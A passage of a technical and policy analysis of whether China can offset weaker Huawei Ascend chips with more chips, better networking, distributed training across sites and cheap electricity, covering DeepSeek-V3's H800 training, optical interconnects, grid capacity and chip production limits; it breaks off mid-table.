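When the Shenzhen team first ran DeepSeek's model on CloudMatrix machines, communication took up more than half of the chips' running time. Better software nearly tripled utilisation. But chips that train a model together must exchange data, and using more chips to get the same result generally means moving more data.

### Four ways to divide the work

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide a training step (the processing of one batch of text) among chips. Developers of large models usually combine several of them.

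| Method | What each chip holds | What it sends | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and a slice of the batch | Proposed changes to every parameter | Once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | A piece of each layer | Partial results that the chips must add together | In every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few whole layers | Each token's intermediate result | When a token moves to the next chip's layers |
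| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Each token's intermediate result | On the way to an expert and back |

Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, because the chips can't start the next calculation until they have combined their partial results. Developers therefore usually keep it inside one server or rack. Pipeline parallelism sends much less data, but chips sit idle while they wait for the first piece of work to reach them. In the simplest schedule:

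idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + pieces in the batch)

When a batch is cut into 64 pieces, the chips are idle 19 per cent of the time with 16 stages and 33 per cent with 32. Newer schedules can remove this idle time but need more memory.

### Why twice the chips give less than twice the output

In data parallelism, each chip receives about two numbers for every parameter in the model, however many chips take part. For a model with 10 billion parameters, that is 20 billion numbers, or 40 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A common data-centre link carries 50 gigabytes per second, so the exchange takes 0.8 seconds. Suppose that 200 chips need 3.2 seconds for the arithmetic in one batch, and that they finish it before they start the exchange:

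| Chips | Arithmetic (seconds) | Exchange (seconds) | Total (seconds) | Output compared with 200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 400 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 800 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,600 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

If programmers overlap the data exchange perfectly with the arithmetic, the exchange adds no time up to 800 chips. Beyond that, extra chips bring no further speedup, because the exchange still takes 0.8 seconds.

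Mixing the four methods makes the decline more gradual. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation in a cluster limited by bandwidth to fall with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the chips would give 1.6 to 1.7 times the output. If the cluster is limited by delays instead, doubling the chips gives no extra output.

If the buyer replaces the 200 chips with 600 that are a third as fast, each chip still has to receive 40 gigabytes, so the network carries three times as much data for the same work. With the best mix of methods, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas imply that the data increases by only about 32 per cent.

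But the larger cluster also has three times as many links. If each weak chip's link is as fast as a strong chip's, the exchange takes no longer than before, though the buyer must spend more on cables and switches to carry the additional traffic. Nvidia's H20, a slow chip with fast links, suits this approach.

Network costs can rise faster than the number of chips. DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that a network with two layers of switches can connect 16,384 chips for about $4,400 per chip. Larger clusters need a third layer, which raises the cost to $7,500 per chip. At those prices, replacing 16,384 strong chips with three times as many weak ones would raise the network's cost from $72 million to about $370 million.

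### The theoretical ceiling

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also calculated how large a three-month training run could get before data movement wasted much of the hardware. They set the limit at the point where utilisation fell below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain. The results below are for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

| Hardware | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
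|---|---|
| V100 (Nvidia, 2017) | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, if NVLink could join any number of chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| The same, with all delays cut to a tenth | 5 × 10³¹ |

These limits are far above the compute used in past training runs. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. Even the V100's limit is 45 times the GPT-5 figure. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 170,000 V100s could complete a GPT-5-sized run in three months. On this model, the network could support that run, and the difficulty would be finding and powering the chips.

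The A100 is much slower than the H100, but its limit is slightly higher because its links are faster relative to its arithmetic speed. Under the equations, when bandwidth is the bottleneck, halving the speed of the links between servers cuts the largest efficient run sixteenfold. Even then, the H100's limit would be 19 times the size of GPT-5's training run.

Delays set a harder limit. In the model, a neural network with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 matrix multiplications in each training step, one after another. If each takes at least 9 microseconds, including delays within and between chips, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds regardless of how many chips share the work. Three months allow about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the run could process nearly 9 quadrillion tokens. Under the usual rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest possible run is about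 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

A developer could avoid this limit by putting more tokens in each batch, which reduces the number of steps. But beyond a point called the critical batch size, adding tokens to a batch improves the model very little. Nobody knows exactly how this size grows as models improve. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows with the sixth root of training compute. When they substituted a faster growth rate that DeepSeek had reported, their estimate of the H100's efficient limit rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The estimate is therefore much better evidence that training runs can grow beyond today's size than of how large they can get.

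DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to nine experts rather than the one assumed in the model, which creates more traffic and lowers the limit. Chip failures, which the model leaves out, lower it further. Rack-scale systems raise the limit by bringing real hardware closer to the table's hypothetical global NVLink, and newer training methods raise it by letting groups of chips exchange results much less often. Rahman's study extends this kind of modelling to chips spread over many sites.

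### Copper and optics

A chip designer can connect chips with copper wire or optical fibre. Copper is cheap and needs no conversion between electricity and light, but at high speeds it works only over short distances. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (2026) puts the reach of simple copper cables well below 2 metres at 200 gigabits per second per lane, while the groups of chips that designers want to connect span 1 to 30 metres. Fibre easily covers that distance, but it needs a transceiver at each end to convert between electrical signals and light, which adds cost, power consumption and another part that can fail. *Comparison of Optical and Electrical Links for Highly-Interconnected Systems* (2023) found that electrical links still had a clear advantage in power consumption.

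Systems built from weaker chips outgrow copper cabling at a lower total computing power. Nvidia can connect all 72 chips in its Blackwell rack with copper, over distances of a metre or two. A CloudMatrix rack of Ascend chips peaks at only about 24 petaflops, against 180 for Nvidia's, so Huawei had to spread its machine over 16 racks and connect them with fibre.

The CloudMatrix 384 uses 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 for every chip, most of them in the scale-up network. Nvidia had announced a similar system in 2022 that would link 256 H100s optically, but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, the transceivers and two layers of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. They thought the approach made more sense for Huawei because China has plenty of electricity and is strong in networking equipment.

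Reliability becomes more important as the machine grows. Zhao and colleagues report that fast links are prone to brief disconnections, which can slow or stop a training job. *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) gives an average of 300 hours between hardware failures for a 1,000-chip Ascend 950 system. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, an 8,192-chip machine would fail about every 37 hours and a 100,000-chip cluster about every 3 hours. If Huawei can meet its target of recovering within 10 minutes in the larger cluster, that would keep lost time to about 6 per cent.

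### Huawei's near-packaged optics

In September 2026 Huawei announced Hi-ONE, an optical component meant to reduce power use and delay. It uses near-packaged optics, which means it sits close to the switch chip. Conventional transceivers plug into the edge of the equipment, so the electrical signal has to cross a circuit board to reach them. Hi-ONE also omits the power-hungry chips that normally clean up the signal. Huawei claimed 66 per cent less power, 90 per cent less delay and ten times the reliability in a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, *Huawei Unveils the Industry's First NPO Optical Engine with Built-in Light Source* (2026).

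The planned Atlas 960 supernode uses copper for short links and Hi-ONE for long ones. According to newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), 5,500 Hi-ONE units replace 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. The unit counts are consistent, since the conventional modules would carry 38.4 petabits per second in total and the Hi-ONE units carry 39.6. If the saving is 66 per cent, conventional optics would have drawn about 830 kilowatts, or 200 watts for each of the 4,096 chips, and Hi-ONE would reduce that to about 70 watts per chip. The saving is nearly as much power as an entire CloudMatrix 384 draws.

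The figures may be optimistic even though they are consistent, and outsiders can't yet test the machine. Huawei plans to sell the air-cooled version in the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled version in the fourth (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布！新款AI芯片将提前9个月推出*). In 2025, the company promised a hundredfold gain in reliability from its optical links, according to Converge Digest.

The million-chip clusters that Huawei has advertised would need a complex network layout. A simpler layout, with two layers of switches, would connect 512,000 chips, according to 凤凰网's *华为副董事长汪涛：发布全球首个NPO技术超节点昇腾960* (2026). These figures are the number of chips the network can connect, and they don't measure how much useful work the chips would do on one training run.

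### DeepSeek-V3 and the slower H800

DeepSeek's V3 model is the best real-world test of a limit on link speed. The company trained it on 2,048 H800s, whose NVLink connections Nvidia had slowed to comply with a link-speed limit that the US government later dropped. Connections between servers were unaffected, and DeepSeek gave each server eight 400-gigabit-per-second network cards, one per chip.

DeepSeek's engineers designed both the training software and the model around these links. They saved enough memory in other ways to avoid tensor parallelism, which depends most on NVLink. Instead, they divided the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread its experts over 64 chips in eight servers, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

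Sending tokens to experts in other servers would normally have caused heavy traffic. The engineers reduced it in three ways:

- They allowed each token to visit experts in no more than four servers. A token crossed the slower network once for each server, and NVLink then passed it to the right chips inside.
- They sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved the traffic in that direction.
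- They wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which feeds work into the pipeline from both ends. While a chip calculates one piece of work, the network carries the data for another. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that this requires two copies of the model's parameters, and that later researchers found the two-ended arrangement unnecessary.

The technical report says that the chips could fully hide this communication behind their calculations, but Zhao and colleagues report that up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks handled network traffic instead of training. The chips also spent about 2 seconds of each 20-second step waiting for work to come down the pipeline. If faster links had freed all those blocks and removed all the waiting, training would have been roughly 30 per cent faster. That is a generous upper bound on the computing time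 DeepSeek lost to the slower links, since H100 clusters have some of the same overheads. It excludes the engineers' time.

DeepSeek reported a utilisation of 43.7 per cent, or 38.9 per cent with a stricter count of the attention calculations. These figures overstate utilisation because DeepSeek measured them against the H800's 16-bit peak speed but did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. Against the 8-bit peak, 43.7 per cent becomes about 22 per cent. Nobody has published results for the same training run on H100s, so the exact effect of the H800's slower links is unknown.

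The whole job took 2.788 million chip-hours, equivalent to 57 days on the full cluster, so the link limit did little to stop DeepSeek. The supply of chips seems to have mattered more. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues wrote that "policy and regulatory constraints" had kept the cluster to just over 2,000. The run shows that good software can make up for slower links on about 2,000 chips, but not how well the same methods would work on 100,000.

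Link speed matters more for how quickly a trained model can answer. Zuo and colleagues explain that DeepSeek generates text by spreading each copy of the model over 144 H800s in 18 servers, so tokens constantly cross the network between servers. Zhao and colleagues calculated that network delays alone would limit each user to 67 tokens per second. The theoretical limit is about 1,200 tokens per second on Nvidia's 72-chip rack, where NVLink connects every chip to every other. Users who want fast answers therefore benefit from large scale-up networks, which is one reason for Huawei to keep building them.

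### Training across distant sites

A buyer who can't put enough chips or power in one place may want to split a training run across several sites. Data parallelism is the easiest method over long distances, because the chips exchange results only once per step. Distance itself adds little delay, because light takes about 24 milliseconds to cross 4,800 kilometres of fibre, while a DeepSeek-V3 training step took 20 seconds.

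Bandwidth is the greater problem. With a trillion-parameter model, each site would have to receive up to 4 terabytes per step, or 1.6 terabits per second at one step every 20 seconds. A large company or a government can install enough fibre for this. Rahman describes a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov that concluded developers could link data centres for a single training run. Their example used 4,800 kilometres of cable to link 23 large sites drawing 10 gigawatts in total.

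Other researchers have tried to reduce the traffic instead. In DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. If they average every 50 steps, the trillion-parameter example needs 32 gigabits per second instead of 1,600. Sites can reduce the traffic further by compressing what they send.

The public demonstrations are still small by frontier standards. The developers of Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, compressed the exchanged data 146-fold with almost no loss of quality, and their chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) introduced a newer version of the method that lets sites work at different speeds and carry on when one of them fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the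 developers of this version trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model matched one trained at a single site on standard language benchmarks.

Chips can be busy almost all the time and still waste much of their work, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Rahman estimates that exchanging results less often wastes 2 to 10 per cent of the computing power, and compression about 1 per cent. Drift usually wastes much more, and the loss grows with the number of copies. In the simulations, two sites keep about 80 per cent of the value of their combined computing power, seven keep 60 per cent, and 34 keep 37 per cent. Larger models lose less to drift. These are extrapolations from smaller experiments, and Rahman describes them as generally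 pessimistic.

The losses from dividing a training run among sites multiply with those from using weaker chips. A developer who needs three weak chips to replace one strong chip would need five if it also spread them across seven sites at 60 per cent efficiency, but it could then use chips that would otherwise be too scattered to work together. Decoupled DiLoCo can also combine different generations of chip in the same run, so a Chinese company could in principle use imported Nvidia chips at one site and Huawei chips at another.

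### Rules that define a cluster

Some proposed rules apply to clusters above a certain size, so regulators have to decide which chips belong to the same cluster. If the definition covers only chips in one building or campus, a developer can split its chips among a few large sites connected by fibre. This costs money and reduces efficiency, but the evidence so far suggests that the efficiency loss is modest when there are only a few sites.

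A definition based on link speed has a different weakness, because there is no speed below which chips suddenly become unable to train a model together. DeepSeek trained models with NVLink at less than half its normal speed. Rahman notes that DiLoCo could in theory work with less than 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the standard connections in a modern data centre. A speed limit low enough to cover that would also cover ordinary broadband. Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed some training-compute thresholds using clusters too small to fall under any proposed registration rule, although with heavy losses on the largest runs.

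A regulator could instead count all the chips that one company controls, or all those working on the same model. This would require rules for linked data centres and information about how their owners use them. Clustering matters little for inference, because users' requests are independent and each site needs only enough chips to hold one copy of the model.

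## Whether electricity can pay for inefficiency

A buyer with enough weak chips and good enough links between them still has to pay for the electricity. Energy in China isn't free, despite Jensen Huang's claim to Dwarkesh Patel that it is, but for a single machine the extra electricity costs much less than the chips. For a whole country, the harder question is how much power the grid can deliver where it is needed.

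### The bill for one machine

To match the 300-petaflop peak of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which draws about 559 kilowatts, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks would need about 242 kilowatts:

145 kilowatts × (300 ÷ 180) = 242 kilowatts

If both ran at full power all year, Huawei's machine would use about 2.8 gigawatt-hours more, which would cost about $167,000 at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. That rate is realistic for China, where average prices in some regions had fallen to 5.6 cents by 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

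The power figures cover chips, networking and storage, but the building also has to be cooled. Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025) reports that a government programme had brought the Chinese average down to 1.48, and that the target for large data centres was 1.25 by 2025. The table shows the yearly cost of the extra electricity at different prices and overheads.

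| Price per kilowatt-hour | Computers only | With a PUE of 1.25 | With a PUE of 1.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | $83,000 | $104,000 | $123,000 |
| 6 cents | $167,000 | $208,000 | $247,000 |
| 9 cents | $250,000 | $313,000 | $370,000 |
| 15 cents | $417,000 | $521,000 | $617,000 |

At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.25, the extra electricity costs about $540 a year for each of the 384 chips. Chinese companies paid roughly $12,000 for each Nvidia H20. If an Ascend 910C costs the same, the extra electricity costs 4.5 per cent of the chip's price each year, or 18 per cent over four years. It would be a smaller share of the whole system's price, which also includes switches and thousands of optical transceivers.

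Transformers, cooling equipment and floor space may add as much again. CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, while two Nvidia racks would exceed its peak speed. If a data centre's building and electrical equipment cost $5 million to $10 million per megawatt of computers, the extra 317 kilowatts would add $1.6 million to $3.2 million in construction costs, or about $106,000 to $211,000 a year over 15 years. These prices are illustrative, and construction in China may well be cheaper.

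A separate estimate from American data centres supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) puts the cost of chips in frontier data centres at roughly ten times the cost of power. For every $100 spent on chips, the operator spends about $10 on power. If the chips used 2.3 to 2.6 times as much energy, the power would cost $23 to $26, and the combined bill would rise by 12 to 15 per cent. This calculation isolates the effect of electricity by assuming that the same computing power costs the same to buy in either country.

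The energy penalty depends on the type of work. For text generation limited by memory bandwidth, CloudMatrix uses only about 250 kilowatts more than the equivalent Nvidia racks, which costs $131,000 a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, excluding cooling. For training in which Nvidia's chips can use 8-bit numbers and Huawei's can't, Huawei's system uses 4.6 times as much energy, and the combined bill in the Epoch AI example rises by a third.

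The Next Platform guessed in *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* that the full cost of the two approaches "might not be all that different", because China pays for more electricity while America pays for denser, more efficient hardware. The calculations above make that plausible as far as electricity is concerned, but comparing the full costs would also require the prices that Huawei's and Nvidia's customers actually pay.

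### Subsidies for domestic chips

Chinese technology companies complained about their power bills. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that local governments had increased subsidies for some of the country's largest data centres, after Beijing told companies to stop using certain Nvidia chips. The discounts cut electricity bills by up to half in provinces with many data centres, such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, only data centres that run on Chinese chips qualify. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) named Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the companies facing higher costs.

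A full 50 per cent discount would cancel most of CloudMatrix's disadvantage in electricity costs. At 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.25, its electricity bill is about $343,000 a year. The discount would reduce that to $171,000, compared with $148,000 for unsubsidised Nvidia racks with the same peak speed. The local government would pay the other half of CloudMatrix's bill, and the grid would still have to supply the same amount of electricity.

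Wccftech, citing the same report, described Chinese chips as 30 to 50 per cent less power-efficient than the H20, which means they would use 1.4 to 2 times as much electricity for the same work. The comparison probably reflects text generation, where the H20's fast memory gives it an advantage, or includes Chinese chips less efficient than the 910C. It can't refer to the 910C's peak arithmetic, because the whole CloudMatrix delivers 0.54 trillion operations per second per watt, while an H20 on its own delivers 0.37.

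Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) argued that cheap power spares Huawei some of the engineering problems Nvidia has to solve. It also predicted that China's AI build-out would accelerate sharply only after the country fixed its chip supply, which cheaper electricity does little to help.

### Matching an American build-out

The inefficiency matters more for a country that wants to match American computing power with Huawei's machines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forecasts that American AI will need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028. Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 30 to 80 gigawatts by 2030, and also tests its argument against 100 gigawatts. AI data centres worldwide had reached about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

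The table multiplies these figures by the published range for CloudMatrix's energy penalty. It assumes that every American chip is as efficient as the GB200, that both countries have the same cooling overhead, and that the Chinese machines run at full power all year.

| American AI capacity (gigawatts) | Chinese capacity for the same peak speed (gigawatts) | Chinese electricity use per year (terawatt-hours) |
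|---|---|---|
| 30 | 69–78 | 600–680 |
| 50 | 115–130 | 1,010–1,140 |
| 80 | 184–208 | 1,610–1,820 |
| 100 | 230–260 | 2,010–2,280 |

China used more than 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to S&P Global. Matching 50 gigawatts of American AI would add about a tenth to that. The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* projects that Chinese demand will grow by 5.5 per cent in 2026, or about 550 terawatt-hours. The AI load would therefore equal about two years of China's normal growth, and the grid would have to supply it on top of that growth.

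The increase is much larger relative to what Chinese data centres use now. Ye reports that the IEA put their consumption at 100 terawatt-hours in 2024, while Chinese government figures put it at 150 to 200 for 2025 and 400 by 2030. Goldman Sachs expected almost 600 by the end of the decade. Even at the top of the government's range for 2025, matching 50 gigawatts would take five times as much electricity as all Chinese data centres used that year.

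The table is also based on a constant efficiency gap. If American chips kept getting 40 per cent more efficient each year, the rate Epoch AI reports for leading AI chips, and Huawei's didn't improve at all, then after four years it would take 440 gigawatts of Huawei chips to match 50 gigawatts of American ones. That is more than a third of China's present electricity use. This is an extreme case, because Huawei's chips are improving.

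### What China can actually deliver

China added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity and 119 of wind in 2025, according to official figures in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). Its total generating capacity rose by 16.1 per cent to 3,890 gigawatts, an increase of about 540 gigawatts after closures. The United States added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage that year, according to Tech Trenches' blog post *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. The post also warns against treating Chinese solar capacity as delivered power.

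Installed capacity is what a plant produces under ideal conditions, while firm capacity is what grid operators can count on when they need it. A solar farm has no firm capacity at night. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reported that wind and solar made up 47.3 per cent of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22 per cent of its electricity output that year. On average they produced about 15 to 16 per cent of their theoretical maximum, so the 434 gigawatts added in 2025 should average a little under 70 gigawatts over a year.

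Excluding wind and solar, the 2025 increase was about 105 gigawatts, mostly from coal, gas, hydroelectric and nuclear plants. The 2024 figure was about 73 gigawatts, based on numbers in the Delaware Valley Journal. These plants can run at night, although droughts limit hydroelectric dams and every plant needs maintenance.

China's generating capacity has recently grown more slowly. It reached 4,160 gigawatts at the end of October 2026, up 10.9 per cent in a year, according to National Energy Administration figures in 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). That is an increase of about 410 gigawatts. Nearly all the slowdown was in solar, and China again added about 100 gigawatts of non-solar capacity.

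Existing plants could also produce more. Plants other than wind and solar generated about 7,800 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 890 gigawatts, from roughly 2,000 gigawatts of capacity, so they ran at about 45 per cent of their maximum. Raising that to 51 per cent would generate enough extra electricity over a year to run CloudMatrix machines that match 50 gigawatts of American AI. Across all types of plant, average use in the first ten months of 2026 fell by 214 hours from the year before, to 2,406 hours out of a possible 7,296. Part of the fall comes from the growing share of wind and solar, which run for fewer hours.

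An annual average can hide a shortage on a hot evening, when people turn on air conditioners as solar output fades. Grid planners therefore use the reserve margin, which is the firm capacity left over at peak demand. This margin can't be calculated from China's capacity totals because they count solar at its full rated output. The totals show that China could generate much more electricity over a year, but not that it could add 115 gigawatts of constant demand without building more plants.

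### The wrong side of the country

China's wind and solar farms are mostly in the north and west, while its biggest cities and most of its data centres are in the east. Since 2022 a national programme called "east data, west computing" has encouraged companies to build data centres near the western wind and solar farms. As Ye explains, the western sites handle work that can wait, such as offline analysis and backups, while eastern ones handle services that need a quick response.

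AI training suits western China because no user is waiting for each result. Inference is harder to move there when people expect fast answers, although a delay of tens of milliseconds across the country matters little for many uses. Data centres also often need a lot of water for cooling, which is a problem in dry western regions, so Gansu and Ningxia require more efficient water use.

The alternative is to send western electricity east, but Ye reports that variable output and the cost of long-distance transmission make trading renewable power between provinces difficult. When a local grid can't use or export all the power its wind and solar farms could generate, operators tell some farms to cut production, which is called curtailment. China curtailed 4.1 per cent of its wind power and 3.2 per cent of its solar power in 2024, according to IEA figures reported by AEA, an energy association.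 Preliminary data put both rates above 5 per cent in 2025.

If 5 per cent of wind and solar output were lost, that would be about 115 terawatt-hours, slightly more than the IEA's estimate for all Chinese data centres in 2024. But this surplus comes on windy or sunny days, so a cluster would sit idle the rest of the time unless the operator had batteries or other power plants. Idle time is costly when the chips are expensive, so even free surplus power may be worth little to a data centre without a reliable supply as well.

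AI clusters are also difficult for a grid to supply. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that an AI data centre's server load can repeatedly swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. It projects that operators worldwide will install 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, partly to smooth these swings. A less efficient cluster needs a larger grid connection for the same work, and probably more equipment to steady its load.

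### The American grid

The usual complaint in the United States is that chips arrive faster than the power to run them. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes that electricity is the most binding limit on American computing capacity. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the country has enough electricity but struggles to get it to data centres.

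NERC, which oversees grid reliability, expects North America's peak summer electricity demand to grow by more than 224 gigawatts in ten years, according to Fortune (2026). AI data centres are driving this increase, which is 69 per cent larger than NERC had forecast a year earlier. New projects usually wait in a queue while the grid operator studies and builds their connections. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of stalled projects worldwide, including power plants, batteries and data centres.

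The IEA's annual outlook, published on 19 November 2026, projects that the world's data centres will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain's peak demand. *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that planned data centres in some of the main growth markets would use more than today's entire peak load if they were all built, though many probably never will be.

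Some American developers avoid the queue by generating power from natural gas on site. The IEA found from satellite images that about a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building. A site without the grid as backup needs spare generators, and the IEA estimates that developers must build 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Gas turbines are scarce after orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States.

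Inefficient chips would make it much harder for a data centre to generate its own power. A one-gigawatt data centre with its own gas plant needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generators. If its chips used 2.3 times as much energy, it would need 3 to 3.9 gigawatts. American companies therefore have a much stronger reason to pay for efficient chips than Chinese companies do.

### Epoch AI's case against the bottleneck

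Epoch AI thinks people exaggerate America's power shortage. Electricity supply barely grew for decades, but Epoch AI argues that this was because demand barely grew either. Real electricity prices stayed roughly flat over the past 20 years, which suggests that customers weren't competing for scarce power. The industry can therefore expand now that AI companies are willing to pay.

The argument relies on several sources of new power. GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the largest turbine makers, plan to build enough turbines to add more than 200 gigawatts of gas capacity worldwide by 2030, though customers other than data centres will want many of them. Solar farms could add another 200 gigawatts in the United States over five years, but Epoch AI counts this as only about 40 gigawatts of data-centre supply because sunlight varies.

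The cheapest source of electricity may be spare capacity. Utilities build enough plants for the hottest and coldest days, so many plants stand partly idle the rest of the year. A data centre that agrees to reduce its load during the hours of highest demand can use this capacity without requiring new plants. Epoch AI cites a study that found room for 76 gigawatts of new data centres if they cut their annual electricity use by 0.25 per cent, spread over about 85 hours a year. Google has signed agreements of this kind in Indiana and Tennessee, but Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has tried it at anything near that scale.

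Epoch AI concludes that power shortages will delay American data centres by months, not years. The IEA's later findings on turbines and spare generators suggest that on-site gas is slower and more expensive than Epoch AI claims, but they don't rule out other sources of power. Epoch AI's argument about cost is stronger. Even if electricity prices tripled, power would cost far less than chips, so a company that has committed billions to chips will pay the premium.

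China can tolerate inefficient chips for the same reason. Using 2.3 times as much electricity increases a Chinese company's power bill about as much as a 2.3-fold rise in the price of power increases an American company's. If American companies can afford that increase to keep expanding, Chinese companies can too.

### Silicon or power?

In their account of CloudMatrix, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that China has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". They pointed out that since 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to the entire American grid's. Fortune (2025) reported that the analyst Rui Ma reached a similar view after touring Chinese AI centres, where people treated electricity as a "solved problem".

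Huawei's own numbers provide a better test. Its roughly 1,000 installed CloudMatrix supernodes would draw about 0.7 gigawatts at full power, including cooling, while China added roughly 105 gigawatts of power plants other than wind and solar in 2025. Even ten million 910Cs would need only about 18 gigawatts. Matching 50 gigawatts of Nvidia's Blackwell systems would take about 64 million 910Cs, more than 160 times as many as the installed supernodes contain, so China would run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity.

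Epoch AI agrees that even with unlimited power, China would still face serious shortfalls in the number and quality of its chips. SemiAnalysis is therefore right that chips are the main constraint today, although "no power constraints" is too strong. Companies complained enough about their electricity bills to win subsidies, and much of the cheapest power is far from the cities. If Chinese factories began making tens of millions of AI chips a year, grid connections and firm capacity could become serious limits within a few years.

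### Where more power is not an option

Cheap electricity doesn't help a data centre that can't get a larger grid connection. If a site near Shanghai has a fixed supply of 100 megawatts, CloudMatrix machines would give it only 38 to 43 per cent of the peak computing power that NVL72 racks would. The owner could build a second site, but that takes time and may put the machines further from users.

The limit is strictest for machines that carry their own power. Some of the military computing that worries US officials, such as missile guidance, may have to happen on board. Suppose a drone can spare 100 watt-hours of its battery for a computer. A computer that draws 50 watts would run for two hours, but one that uses 2.3 times as much energy for the same work would run for 52 minutes. A larger battery would add weight and shorten the flight. The 2.3 figure comes from data-centre systems, so the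 ratio for small on-board chips could be quite different.

A military can still train the drone's model in an inefficient data centre, where the extra electricity is affordable. It can also run the model there and send instructions by radio, as long as the enemy doesn't jam the signal.

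## Whether there are enough chips to substitute

Matching 50 gigawatts of American AI would take about 64 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so at that rate it would need 80 years to make enough. Production depends on a chain of factories, so the scarcest part limits how much faster Huawei can go.

### How one shortage caps the total

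A foundry prints circuits on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, and cuts it into dies. The share of dies that work is called the yield. A memory company separately makes stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then joins the dies and stacks into a finished chip and tests it. A 910C has two logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and eight HBM stacks:

finished 910Cs = the smaller of (good dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8) × packaging yield

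Huawei began with large stockpiles of foreign-made dies and HBM. In their April 2025 account of CloudMatrix, Patel and colleagues counted 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, which Huawei had obtained through another company, Sophgo, despite American sanctions. Those dies were enough for 1.05 million 910Cs and 800,000 of the older 910Bs, which have one die each. Huawei had also stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. If a 910B needs four stacks, using all the dies would require 11.6 million stacks, so the two stockpiles nearly matched.

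Chinese factories' output was much less balanced. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, forecast what they could supply in 2026 without foreign memory:

| Part | Forecast supply in 2026 | Needed per 910C | 910Cs this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good logic dies | over 10 million | 2 | over 5 million |
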